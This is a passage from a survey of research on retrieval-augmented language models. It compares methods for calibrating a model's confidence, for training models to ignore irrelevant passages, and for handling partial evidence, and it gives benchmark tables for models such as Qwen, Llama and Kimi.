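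That is why SuffiCE trains on many states of each question. In a control experiment, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B for the same number of steps on complete evidence only. It learned which questions were hard, but it did worse than SuffiCE on all three datasets. On MIMIC its average squared error was 0.130, compared with 0.098 for SuffiCE and 0.124 for the model before any training. The result supports the general idea behind RATD, although SuffiCE trains the model to estimate its chance of being right rather than to answer.

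### Results by model and dataset

The table gives each model's Brier score and AUROC. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the success rate, so lower is better. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. "Rescaled" means Platt scaling, which stretches or shifts the untrained confidence using two numbers fitted to the training data. AUROC stays the same because rescaling doesn't change the ranking.

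| Model | Dataset | Brier, untrained | Brier, rescaled | Brier, SuffiCE | AUROC, untrained | AUROC, SuffiCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | MIMIC | 0.219 | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.686 | 0.844 |
| Kimi K2.6 | MedQA | 0.223 | 0.150 | 0.141 | 0.707 | 0.795 |
| Kimi K2.6 | MuSiQue | 0.184 | 0.142 | 0.134 | 0.750 | 0.787 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | MIMIC | 0.127 | 0.099 | 0.080 | 0.788 | 0.857 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | MedQA | 0.143 | 0.126 | 0.091 | 0.744 | 0.826 |
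| Qwen3.8-27B | MuSiQue | 0.182 | 0.123 | 0.092 | 0.738 | 0.830 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | MIMIC | 0.124 | 0.110 | 0.098 | 0.689 | 0.819 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | MedQA | 0.268 | 0.134 | 0.107 | 0.746 | 0.815 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | MuSiQue | 0.197 | 0.099 | 0.078 | 0.752 | 0.828 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | MIMIC | 0.143 | 0.097 | 0.085 | 0.761 | 0.830 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | MedQA | 0.132 | 0.108 | 0.103 | 0.763 | 0.773 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | MuSiQue | 0.122 | 0.097 | 0.086 | 0.779 | 0.818 |

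SuffiCE has the best score in every row, but simple rescaling accounts for more than half of the improvement in the Brier score in 11 of the 12 rows. Much of the original error was therefore general overconfidence or underconfidence. Qwen3.5-9B was overconfident on all three datasets and Kimi K2.6 was underconfident on all three, so a developer would have to fit the correction to each model.

Training gives a higher AUROC than rescaling does, and a stronger correlation between changes in confidence and changes in success across states of the same question. On MuSiQue, that correlation was between 0.39 and 0.43 after rescaling and between 0.61 and 0.72 with SuffiCE.

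The estimates for individual contexts are still rough. The best Brier score in the table, 0.078, corresponds to a typical error of about 28 percentage points, and the worst SuffiCE score, 0.141, corresponds to about 38. Sampling only ten answers per state explains less than a tenth of this error.

One MedQA case shows both the improvement and the remaining error. A two-day-old boy is vomiting and has a swollen abdomen. The correct diagnosis is Hirschsprung disease, in which part of the bowel lacks nerve cells. An X-ray suggests a blockage, which could have several causes, and a biopsy confirms the diagnosis.

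| Evidence | Right answers out of ten | Confidence, untrained | Confidence, SuffiCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 2 | 96% | 50% |
| History and examination | 4 | 99% | 47% |
| History and X-ray | 4 | 99% | 51% |
| History, X-ray and biopsy | 10 | 100% | 97% |
| Everything | 10 | 100% | 97% |

With a penalty of 3, the untrained model would answer from the history alone, even though it is right only 20% of the time at that point. The trained model would wait for the biopsy. But the trained model's 50% confidence from the history alone is still far too high, and with a penalty below 1 it would also answer too early.

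Better estimates of the chance of being right do not give a model more information. When Li and colleagues let a model answer only the 10% of MuSiQue cases in which it was most confident, SuffiCE raised accuracy from 55.2% to 68.9%. Despite this large gain, a system that answers only when its estimated chance of being right is at least 75% should still abstain on most of those cases.

### Answering or searching again

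SuffiCE offers "seek more information" as the alternative to answering, but its training target doesn't measure whether seeking would help. If a model answers correctly 40% of the time from a given state, its confidence should be 40% whether the missing fact could be found with one more search or is absent from the corpus.

A full decision has to compare the value of stopping now with the value of stopping later. Stopping with a chance p of being right is worth

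V(p) = max(0, p − c(1 − p)),

because the system can always abstain for 0 points. If another search costs k points and would change the chance of being right to p′, which the system cannot know in advance, searching is worthwhile when the expected value of V(p′), minus k, is greater than V(p).

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and abstaining scores 0. If the model has a 40% chance of being right, answering would lose points on average, so it should abstain unless it can search for more evidence. If a search has an even chance of finding a passage that raises the model's chance of being right to 95%, it is worth 0.5 × (0.95 − 3 × 0.05) = 0.4 points, and the system should search if doing so deducts fewer points than that. If the corpus lacks the fact, the system should abstain at once. Searching can also help when the model is already above the threshold for answering.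 At 85%, answering is worth 0.4 points, and a search certain to raise the chance to 95% would double that.

SuffiCE gives p but not the chance that a search will succeed. The controller in BELIEFRAG estimates that chance, so the two methods could complement each other.

A bad estimate of p can also end a search too soon. In some MuSiQue questions, each fact is needed to look up the next. With the first two of three supporting paragraphs, the untrained model's average confidence was 71%, although it was right only 6% of the time. A search agent that stopped at 70% confidence would often stop one step before the answer. SuffiCE lowered the confidence at that point to 16%, and the confidence rose only when the last paragraph was added. The untrained model apparently treated each relevant paragraph as progress, even though the first two contain almost nothing to help it guess the answer.

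Li and colleagues chose the evidence in advance instead of letting the model search, so they did not test whether SuffiCE would improve the decisions of a working search agent. Such an agent would encounter contexts unlike those in training, such as a passage about a different person with the same name.

### New models and new kinds of question

The estimate is specific to one answering model, prompt and way of sampling answers. When a developer replaces that model, the old success rates no longer apply. Collecting new ones for the MuSiQue training set means sampling and grading 15,000 answers, ten for each of 1,500 states. This is a modest amount of work, but the developer has to repeat it with every upgrade.

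One model can estimate another's chance of being right. Li and colleagues trained three Qwen models to predict the success rates of Kimi K2.6 without showing them its answers. The 27-billion-parameter version matched or beat Kimi's own trained estimates in Brier score on every dataset, while the 4-billion-parameter version did much worse. A company could use a fairly small model to decide when a larger one should answer, though a very small model probably wouldn't work well.

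Both SuffiCE and the regression that Joren and colleagues use need training questions with known answers. A hospital or law firm that wants to search its own files would have to write such questions and decide what counts as a right answer to each. The set need not be large, since SuffiCE used only 140 to 200 questions per dataset.

Unfamiliar questions are a more serious problem. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on one medical dataset and tested it on the other:

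| Training and test | Measure | Untrained | Trained on the other dataset | Trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC, then MedQA | Brier | 0.268 | 0.189 | 0.107 |
| MIMIC, then MedQA | AUROC | 0.746 | 0.779 | 0.815 |
| MedQA, then MIMIC | Brier | 0.124 | 0.167 | 0.098 |
| MedQA, then MIMIC | AUROC | 0.689 | 0.746 | 0.819 |

Training on either MIMIC or MedQA improved the model's ranking on the other, so the model had learned something general about which evidence settles a diagnosis. Its calibration did not transfer. The model is right about 81% of the time on MIMIC and 50% on MedQA, and its confidence on the new dataset stayed close to its accuracy on the one it had trained on. After training on MedQA, it was underconfident on MIMIC, and its Brier score there was worse than before training. Both datasets are about diagnosis, so transfer from medicine to a field such as tax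 law could be harder.

This matters because the threshold rule uses the confidence values themselves, not just their ranking. A good ranking is enough for a system that must answer exactly half of its questions, but a system that must be right at least 90% of the time needs confidence values that match its actual accuracy. Rescaling the values on a sample of the new questions could correct much of the error, since the ranking is already fairly good, but the developer would need the right answers to that sample.

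The second school would object to this rule even if the estimate were perfect, because a model following it would also answer when it is confident from memory alone. If users need a passage to check the answer against, a system could answer only when the estimate is high and the context is labeled sufficient, but it would then withhold more right answers.

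## Whether models learn to ignore irrelevant passages

A model that ignores a useless passage can still rely on any useful ones in the context. If the whole context is irrelevant, the model has only its parametric knowledge and any clues in the question, such as the word "always" in the question about teenagers. At best, it will then be as accurate as it would have been with no context.

Training a model to ignore irrelevant passages can at most restore the accuracy it has with no context. If it answers a share A of questions correctly with no context and a share D with an irrelevant one, it can gain at most A − D. The 440-million-parameter baseline that Hartill and colleagues compared with their RATD model got 5.4% of Natural Questions right with no context, so it could gain at most 5.4 points on such questions. A larger model can answer more questions correctly without context, so irrelevant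 passages can lower its accuracy more and training can recover more.

### Training on a mixture of passages

Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023), in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, measured both the damage and the recovery. They call a model robust if relevant passages improve its answers and irrelevant ones do no harm. Llama-2-13B, an open model from Meta with 13 billion parameters, fell well short of that when it had only a few worked examples in its prompt:

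| Dataset | No passage | Top search result | Low-ranked result | Random passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 29.6 | 40.6 | 31.0 | 22.0 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 32.0 | 53.1 | 29.6 | 17.5 |
| Bamboogle (multi-hop) | 47.4 | 62.7 | 38.1 | 26.3 |
| StrategyQA | 65.6 | 59.6 | 62.1 | 52.7 |
| Fermi (estimation) | 27.7 | 25.6 | 23.6 | 13.8 |

Random passages lowered every score, and even the top Google result lowered scores on StrategyQA and Fermi. This was partly because the worked examples included passages, which seems to have taught the model to rely on whatever passage came next. When the examples had no passages, random passages lowered scores by 1.4 to 7.9 points instead of 7.6 to 21.1.

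An irrelevant passage can suggest a wrong answer. Llama-2-13B could name the actor who played Jason on the soap opera *General Hospital*, but answered incorrectly when given a passage about an actor named Jason who was known for another role. Irrelevant text can also cause errors without supplying the wrong answer. When Yoran and colleagues examined errors on Natural Questions, the wrong answer appeared in the passage in 77% of cases with low-ranked results but only 37% with random passages. On multi-hop questions, the model works by generating simpler questions. With random passages, it failed to reach any answer within five steps on over a third of the questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA and StrategyQA.

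Their training method, RetRobust, pairs each question with the top search result, a low-ranked result or a passage retrieved for a different question, chosen with equal probability. The target is the correct answer in every case, as in RATD. They used 1,000 examples for Natural Questions and about 1,500 for each of the two multi-hop datasets. They built each multi-hop set from 500 questions or fewer, using a larger model to write the intermediate questions and answers.

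Unlike Hartill and colleagues, they first removed single-hop questions that were too hard for code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters. They did this to avoid training their own model, Llama-2-13B, to hallucinate. If the answer is neither in the passage nor in what the model has already learned, training teaches the model to give an answer it has no basis for. They acknowledge that the filter is imperfect, because code-davinci-002 may be able to answer questions that Llama-2-13B cannot.

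They compared RetRobust with training on questions alone and with training on top results only. The scores are averages over three training runs:

| Dataset | Passage in the test | Trained without passages | Trained on top results | RetRobust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | None | 34.1 | – | – |
| Natural Questions | Top result | 42.8 | 46.3 | 45.7 |
| Natural Questions | Low-ranked | 37.0 | 38.2 | 37.9 |
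| Natural Questions | Random | 31.1 | 31.4 | 33.8 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | None | 42.2 | – | – |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Top result | 64.6 | 66.7 | 66.9 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Low-ranked | 40.8 | 43.9 | 45.0 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Random | 40.4 | 37.5 | 41.6 |
| StrategyQA | None | 69.8 | – | – |
| StrategyQA | Top result | 67.1 | 69.0 | 70.1 |
| StrategyQA | Low-ranked | 66.6 | 68.1 | 68.6 |
| StrategyQA | Random | 66.6 | 66.9 | 69.9 |

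With random passages, RetRobust scored within 0.6 points of the model that trained and answered without passages, which is almost the best a model can do by ignoring the passage. When both were given passages at test time, RetRobust beat the model trained without them by an average of 2.7 points with top results, 2.4 with low-ranked results and 2.4 with random passages. It beat the model trained only on top results by 3.2 points with random passages, but by just 0.2 with top results and 0.4 with low-ranked ones. The bad passages in the training data therefore helped mainly when the test passage was completely irrelevant, which is rare with a good search engine.

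These tests used the same datasets as the training. Yoran and colleagues also trained models on a mixture of 2WikiMultiHopQA and StrategyQA and tested them on two unseen datasets, Bamboogle and Fermi. On Bamboogle with random passages, RetRobust scored 43.6, the model trained on top results scored 38.4, and the model trained without passages scored 29.8. On Fermi, the three were within about 3 points of one another. Bamboogle's test has only about 120 questions, so this is modest evidence that the skill transfers.

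### Why filtering discarded useful passages

Yoran and colleagues tried a filter for models that developers cannot retrain. The model answers twice, first with the passage and then without it. A small entailment model then checks whether the passage entails the first answer. If it does not, the system uses the second answer.

The filter almost eliminated the harm from random passages, but it removed much of the benefit of good ones. When the model was given the top retrieved passages, the filter lowered its score from 53.1 to 39.0 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and from 40.6 to 37.0 on Natural Questions. The entailment model gave a low probability of entailment to 83% of the 2WikiMultiHopQA cases, but retrieval raised accuracy by 12 points in those cases.

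Yoran and colleagues read a sample of cases where the filter would have rejected a helpful passage. In about half, the entailment model was wrong. In at least a third of the others, the question-answering model's answer or reasoning was correct even though the passage did not entail it, perhaps because the model had combined the passage with its own knowledge. Multi-hop questions make both problems worse, since the filter rejects the retrieved evidence if any intermediate answer fails the test.

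### Choosing between the context and memory

Earlier work asked a related question, which is whether a model trusts a passage that contradicts what it remembers. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, replaced the answer in a passage with another name. One altered passage states that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, and the expected answer to the question of whom it fought in the First World War becomes "Taiwan". Among questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage, they measured

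M = p(original) / (p(original) + p(substitute)),

where each p is the share of altered passages after which the model gave that answer. A high M means that the model was mostly answering from memory.

With altered passages added to the training data, M fell from 27.1% to 1.9% on test questions whose answers also occurred in training. The model also became better at reading normal passages, with accuracy rising from 32.9% to 40.0% on questions whose answers did not occur in training.

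They also found that the worse the retrieved passages in the training data, the more often the model ignored an altered passage and gave the answer it had memorized. This is a possible problem for RATD, because if passages often fail to support the target, the model can learn to ignore all passages, including useful ones.

Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, tried to teach both habits at once. Their method, knowledge-aware fine-tuning (KAFT), changes the target according to the context:

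| Context | Target |
|---|---|
| Relevant | The correct answer |
| Altered to support a false answer | The false answer |
| Irrelevant or empty | Whatever the model answered before training, with no context |

The last row means that M′(q, c) = M(q), where M is the model before training and M′ is the model after training. The old answer may be wrong, but the model can at least produce it without the context.

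As a comparison, they trained models to give the correct answer whatever the context, which is also the RATD rule. They then tested how often each model followed an altered passage:

| Training data | PaLM 62B | T5 XXL |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer as the target, whatever the context | 15% | 37% |
| KAFT without altered passages, loose check for relevance | 20% | 51% |
| KAFT without altered passages, strict check for relevance | 33% | 54% |
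| The same, without the TriviaQA dataset | 52% | 69% |

TriviaQA's contexts come from a retriever and often do not support the answer, so each row has fewer mismatches between context and target than the one above. The models followed the context more often as the mismatches became rarer. The last step also removes a whole dataset, so the improvement may have other causes.

This test uses facts that all five models in the study had already learned. A small model that has learned few such facts is less likely to override a passage. In experiments by Longpre and colleagues, M rose from under 15% to at least 50% on familiar questions as the model grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. RATD-style training may therefore do less damage to a small model than to a large one. Some developers would also want their model to reject a passage that describes a war with Taiwan.

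Training models to give the correct answer regardless of context also failed to teach them to ignore irrelevant passages in Li and colleagues' study. After this training, the models copied wrong answers from the passage more often on unanswerable questions from SQuAD 2.0. RetRobust had the same kind of target and did much better. One likely reason is that Yoran and colleagues removed many of the questions that their model could not have answered from memory. The passages also differed, since a SQuAD 2.0 passage contains a tempting wrong answer and a random one usually does not. Li and colleagues also counted any answer not copied from the passage as a success, even if it was false.

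KAFT counts a context as relevant only if it entails the answer, so it trains models to ignore partial evidence as well as useless text. Hartill and colleagues distinguish RATD from KAFT for this reason.

### Leaving out the key document

Retrieval Augmented Fine Tuning, or RAFT, gives a model better memorised knowledge to fall back on. Zhang, Patil and colleagues (*RAFT*, 2024) designed it for models that will answer questions about one fixed collection, such as a company's documents. They compare ordinary fine-tuning to memorising the textbook or answering practice questions without it, and retrieval without fine-tuning to taking an open-book exam without studying. RAFT aims to combine studying with access to the book.

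For a share P of the training questions, the context contains the key document and several distractors. For the rest, it contains only distractors, but the target stays the same. Zhang and colleagues say this forces the model to memorise answers. The target also includes reasoning that quotes the key document. When that document is missing, the model is therefore trained to quote text that is not in its context.

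They tested the method on Llama-2-7B. The last three datasets in the table ask for code that calls a suitable machine-learning model.

| Dataset | Fine-tuned and tested without documents | Same model, tested with documents | RAFT | RAFT without written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 59.7 | 71.6 | 73.3 | 68.3 |
| HotpotQA | 6.4 | 4.4 | 35.3 | 25.6 |
| Hugging Face | 61.1 | 42.6 | 74.0 | 59.1 |
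| Torch Hub | 84.9 | 82.8 | 85.0 | 86.6 |
| TensorFlow Hub | 86.6 | 60.3 | 86.9 | 83.2 |

Giving documents to a model trained without them lowered four of its five scores, by as much as 26 points. RAFT prevented these drops, which was its main benefit on Torch Hub and TensorFlow Hub, where it did no better than the model without documents. Much of its improvement on the other datasets came from the written reasoning. Without that reasoning, RAFT scored below the better of the two ordinary fine-tuning results on both PubMedQA and Hugging Face.

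A recent variant trains the model to abstain instead of memorising answers. *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also gives the model only distractors for 30% of its training questions, but a larger model writes the target answers and is instructed to say when the documents are not enough to answer the question. In regulatory work, a remembered answer is of little use if nobody can cite the rule behind it.

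### Whether newer models still need special training

*Revisiting Robust RAG* (Ding, Tao and colleagues, 2025) compared several training strategies across model generations. Each model received five retrieved passages per test question. The table shows the percentage of exact matches on Natural Questions. "Gold" means a passage that contains the correct answer.

| Passage used in training | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
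|---|---|---|
| Gold, dropping questions whose search found none | 32.2 | 35.2 |
| Gold, or the top result if the search found none | 36.5 | 41.4 |
| Top result | 40.2 | 44.4 |
| Random result from the question's own search | 38.2 | 43.4 |
| Result from another question's search | 37.1 | 42.5 |
| RetRobust mixture | 37.7 | 43.3 |
| Several kinds, with a penalty for uneven results (RAAT) | 42.9 | 42.3 |
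| Several kinds, with a penalty for uneven results (IRM) | 41.0 | 41.1 |

The two penalty methods helped the older model most, but simply training on the top result worked better for the newer one. Ding and colleagues report that the gap between the best and worst strategies fell from 21.87% to 7.90%, and conclude that stronger models have little need for complex training.

Those percentages are relative differences and exaggerate the change. The 7.90% leaves out the table's first strategy, which had the lowest score, and the 21.87% does not follow from the published scores. With every strategy included, the best strategy beat the worst by 33% for Llama 2 and 26% for Llama 3.

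Much of the remaining gap comes from dropping the questions whose search failed. Including them in training, with the top result as context and the correct answer as the target, raised Llama 3's score from 35.2 to 41.4. Newer models may not need special penalties or carefully mixed passages, but they still gained from training on failed searches. This supports the basic idea of RATD, although keeping those questions also gave the model more training data.

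Passages from another question's search worked about as well as gold ones, partly because fine-tuning also teaches a model to give short answers in the expected form. Llama 2 scored only 1.2% on this test before fine-tuning, probably more because of the style of its answers than because it lacked knowledge.

### Small models

Model size changes which passages are best for training. Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters scored 19.3% on Natural Questions after training on gold passages and 16.3% after training on random search results. At 3 billion parameters, gold passages were still slightly ahead on Natural Questions, at 30.1% against 29.3%, but the two were level on HotpotQA. Models with 7 billion parameters or more usually scored higher after training on random results, by up to 2.4 points. Llama-3-70B was an exception and scored about one point higher after training on gold passages.

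RATD helped a model with only 440 million parameters, which is surprising if small models learn best from gold passages. But the experiments compared different things. Ding and colleagues replaced gold passages with random ones, whereas Hartill and colleagues added retrieved contexts to their existing training data. RATD also uses the best evidence from up to four rounds of searching, not a random result. When the half-billion-parameter version of Qwen was trained on the top result, it scored 18.0%, much closer to its score with gold passages than when it was trained on random results. The "gold" strategy also included some incomplete evidence, because it used the top result whenever the search had found no gold passage.

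The two studies also tested different skills. Ding and colleagues trained and tested on the same dataset, while most of the tests of RATD used unseen questions. No version of the small model was trained on complete contexts, so it is unclear whether better evidence would have helped it even more. The model can recall few facts, so learning to ignore a useless context and answer from memory can explain little of its improvement. It more plausibly learned to find the useful sentence among irrelevant ones, which is consistent with its improvement when retrieved passages followed a larger model's explanation.

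Telling small models to ignore unhelpful context is no substitute for training them to do so. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-3B on 200 questions. The model answered 19.5% correctly without retrieval and 12.0% when told to answer from the retrieved context. Telling it to use the context only if that helped, and otherwise to rely on its own knowledge, raised the score to just 12.5%. Models with 3 billion parameters or fewer lost about as many previously correct answers when the added passages contained the answer as when they were useless. Adding any context seems to disrupt these models, whatever it contains.

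### Larger models

Larger models cope much better with irrelevant passages. *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 1,891 questions with 5 to 100 retrieved documents per question. It measured how often answers with retrieval were at least as good as answers without it, how often adding more documents did not make answers worse, and how little the order of the documents affected the results. Every model scored above 75% on all three measures.

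Retrieval can be harmless on most questions and still spoil a large share of the answers a model would have gotten right. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60% of the questions and retrieval does no harm in 90% of cases. If the other 10% are all questions the model would have answered correctly by itself, retrieval makes it miss a sixth of the questions it knew. Average accuracy won't show this loss if retrieval corrects as many answers as it spoils. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) reports such changes in individual answers when the context contains irrelevant text, and *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) also finds that text without evidence makes models perform worse.

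The models were least robust on company help-centre questions, which need long answers. Qwen and GPT models also became noticeably less robust when Cao and colleagues turned off or minimised their reasoning, even on questions that need only one fact. The documents came from ordinary searches and often contained the answer, so these results mostly show how well models find useful text among useless text. They are weaker evidence of what models do when the whole context is irrelevant.

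Cao and colleagues also had each model first answer from memory, then added that draft to the prompt with the documents so the model had an explicit answer to fall back on. This made most models slightly more robust but also less likely to use the documents. Every model except the Claude models had a lower best score with the draft than without it.

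## Whether partial evidence leads models to right or wrong answers

Partial evidence, unlike irrelevant context, can make a model more accurate than it would be with no context. It can also lead a model to answer wrongly when it would otherwise have abstained. Most research on this tests models as released, without further training on incomplete contexts.

### Right answers from insufficient contexts

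The leading models of 2024 that Joren and colleagues tested gave about 35–62% right answers from insufficient contexts. The table shows the percentage for each dataset and includes Gemma 27B as an example of a smaller model.

| Model | FreshQA, sufficient | FreshQA, insufficient | MuSiQue, sufficient | MuSiQue, insufficient | HotpotQA, sufficient | HotpotQA, insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
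| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.1 | 41.2 | 83.4 | 49.5 | 67.5 | 49.4 |
| GPT-4o | 89.1 | 44.1 | 83.4 | 61.4 | 71.9 | 59.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.1 | 33.3 | 74.0 | 40.4 | 66.7 | 38.3 |
| Gemma 27B | 27.5 | 6.9 | 23.3 | 10.1 | 64.1 | 37.9 |

Joren and colleagues read such correct answers and found eight explanations for them. The last column groups the explanations by whether the model inferred the answer, remembered it or was right by chance.

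| Explanation | Example | Source of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no question | Whether the United States has a total eclipse this year | Luck, half the time |
| Few options | Which of two bands, Chvrches or Goodbye Mr. Mackenzie, has more members | Luck |
| Unstated link | Who first voiced the character from *Mickey's Safari in Letterland* | Inference |
| Missing fact | Which television role an actress in *Claudine's Return* had played | Memory, combined with the context |
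| Very long chain | How many cyclists have won all three women's equivalents of the Grand Tours in one year | Inference across several lists |
| Ambiguous question | Who is married to a cast member of *King of the Mountain* | Luck in choosing the intended person |
| Grading or labelling error | – | None |
| Answer already known | – | Memory |

Only two of the eight cases involve inferring the answer from the context, and a third combines the context with memory. Joren and colleagues do not count how often each occurs, but they think most of the answers came from the models' memory. GPT-4o, for instance, answered 48.0% of the HotpotQA questions correctly without context. Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because models still gave many right answers after the researchers removed the questions the models could answer without context.

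### A harder set of questions

Models did much worse on the 115 question-and-context pairs that people had labelled. Even the insufficient contexts in this set often mention the person or thing in the question. In an example from Rashtchian and Juan's *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (2025), the question asks which laboratory's room 404 gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. The passage explains what causes a 404 error but doesn't mention a laboratory.

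On the 52 pairs with insufficient contexts, the models did as follows:

| Model | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Share of its answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% | 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% | 21% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% | 29% |
| Gemma 27B | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% | 22% |

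Four of the five models gave at least twice as many wrong answers as right ones. With 52 questions, 9.6% is only five right answers, so the differences between models are uncertain, but the gap between this set and the standard datasets is too large to be chance. Labelling errors may explain part of the gap, since an automatic classifier sometimes marks a sufficient context as insufficient, which adds easy questions to the insufficient group. The questions also differ, as many in the human-labelled set ask for a single fact about a particular person or thing, which is hard to guess.

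Supplying any context also made models less likely to abstain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, while GPT-4o went from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this drop is desirable, because many of the retrieved contexts were sufficient. Rashtchian and Juan report a more worrying result for Gemma, which answered 10.2% of questions incorrectly with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. The second figure covers only questions whose retrieved context was insufficient, which are probably harder than average, so the context may not have caused the whole increase.

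### Passages that name only the broader family

Rayeed and colleagues also tested how models respond to passages that name only the broader category an answer belongs to. They call giving a specific answer based on such a passage Category-Level Answering from Deficient Evidence (CLADE).

The test had 856 multiple-choice questions about which disease a drug treats, or which disease makes it unsafe. Each question offered five diseases and a sixth option, "Not enough information to tell". The model read up to 1,800 characters from the drug's Wikipedia article and PubMed abstracts, and this text named the exact disease, only its family, or neither. The main results use the 481 questions whose wrong options were all close relatives of the right disease, which makes them harder to rule out from the family name. In the table, precision is the share of a model's answers that were right.

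| Model | Abstained: exact name | Abstained: family only | Abstained: neither | Precision: exact name | Precision: family only | Precision: neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 8.5% | 9.8% | 20.6% | 84.5% | 38.1% | 36.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5% | 55.3% | 83.8% | 95.0% | 59.4% | 84.6% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 7.5% | 18.1% | 45.0% | 83.7% | 45.5% | 55.7% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 43.3% | 75.0% | 90.6% | 53.3% | 60.0% |
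| Qwen2.5 14B | 29.2% | 58.6% | 85.6% | 96.0% | 58.4% | 82.6% |

Every model abstained less when the page named the family than when it named neither. However, the three groups contain different questions, and the models were already more willing to answer the family-only ones before reading anything. Rayeed and colleagues therefore compared each model's response to a question with its response to the same question without a page. For the three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the average changes in percentage points were:

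| Outcome | Change with a family-only page | Change with a page naming neither | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstained | +14.7 | +28.5 | −13.8 |
| Right | −3.7 | −9.8 | +6.1 |
| Wrong | −11.0 | −18.8 | +7.7 |

These models were more cautious with either kind of page than with no page, the opposite of what Joren and colleagues found. One possible reason is that the option "Not enough information to tell" prompts the model to check the page. The family-only page prevented fewer wrong answers than the page naming neither, but it did not increase wrong answers overall. The effect was large for OLMo 2 and Granite, but close to zero for Qwen2.5 7B.

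The results for partial evidence were worse on 833 questions about which species another species eats, hunts, pollinates or parasitizes. Pages naming only the genus or family raised the share of wrong answers by 11.6 points and right answers by 2.7, compared with pages that named neither. Precision on the family-only pages was 22–28%, compared with 20% for picking one of the five species at random. One question asked which plant the American painted lady butterfly feeds on. The page named the genus *Antennaria*, but all five options were species of *Antennaria*. OLMo 2 and Granite abstained without the page, but each chose a wrong species with it.

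### Replacing the exact name

To test the effect of the family name itself, Rayeed and colleagues took 130 disease questions whose pages named the answer and edited the pages. One version replaced the exact name with the family name, so "familial hyperlipidemia" became "hyperlipidemia". Another deleted every sentence that mentioned the answer. These are the averages for the same three models:

| Version of the page | Abstained | Right | Wrong |
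|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19% | 70% | 11% |
| Family name in place of the exact name | 31% | 49% | 20% |
| Sentences deleted | 48% | 37% | 15% |

The models' abstention rate was 17.4 points lower with the family name than with the sentences deleted, so the name caused them to answer more often. Right answers accounted for 12.3 of those points and wrong answers for 5.1. About 71% of the models' answers were right with either version, so the name did not make their answers less reliable.

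Whether the extra answers are worth having depends on the penalty for a wrong one. With the scoring used earlier (1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining), they pay as long as the penalty is below the number of extra right answers divided by the number of extra wrong ones:

| Comparison | Extra right answers | Extra wrong answers | Worthwhile if the penalty is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseases, edited pages | 12.3 | 5.1 | 2.4 |
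| Diseases, naturally family-only pages | 6.1 | 7.7 | 0.8 |
| Species, edited pages | 21.0 | 6.7 | 3.1 |
| Species, naturally family-only pages | 2.7 | 11.6 | 0.2 |

The edited pages look much more helpful than the natural ones, probably in part because the models had learned more of the facts that reference works state outright. Without a page, they correctly answered 51–65% of the disease questions whose pages named the answer, but only 33–37% of those whose pages named only the family. A family name may be enough for a model to recall a fact it has learned, but it cannot supply one the model never learned.

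Second, the edit sometimes makes the question easy, because it replaces the answer with the category immediately above it, and some of the wrong options may lie outside that category. In one question about what an eel eats, the five candidate fish come from four genera, and the right one is the only *Hymenocephalus*. Replacing the species with its genus in a question like that would reveal the answer. The natural pages are therefore a better guide to how a retriever's partial evidence affects models' answers.

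The scoring is slightly too harsh, though. The database lists moxifloxacin as a treatment for *Klebsiella* pneumonia, but the page mentioned only pneumonia. All five models chose a different kind of pneumonia and were marked wrong, even though two chose Legionnaires' disease, which the drug does treat.

### Three remedies that failed

Rayeed and colleagues tried three simple ways to stop models from guessing on family-only pages, the first of which was to keep only confident answers. On pages with the exact name, a model's confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one 73–87% of the time. On family-only pages, this fell to 59–72%, where 50% is chance. Qwen2.5 14B gave its wrong answers an average probability of 99%, slightly higher than for its right ones, so a confidence threshold would have kept most of the errors. These models had not been trained to improve their confidence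 estimates, as SuffiCE does.

Increasing model size also had limited benefit. Among Qwen2.5 models, precision on family-only pages rose from 38.1% at 0.5 billion parameters to 59.4% at 7 billion, then stayed about level at 58.4% at 14 billion.

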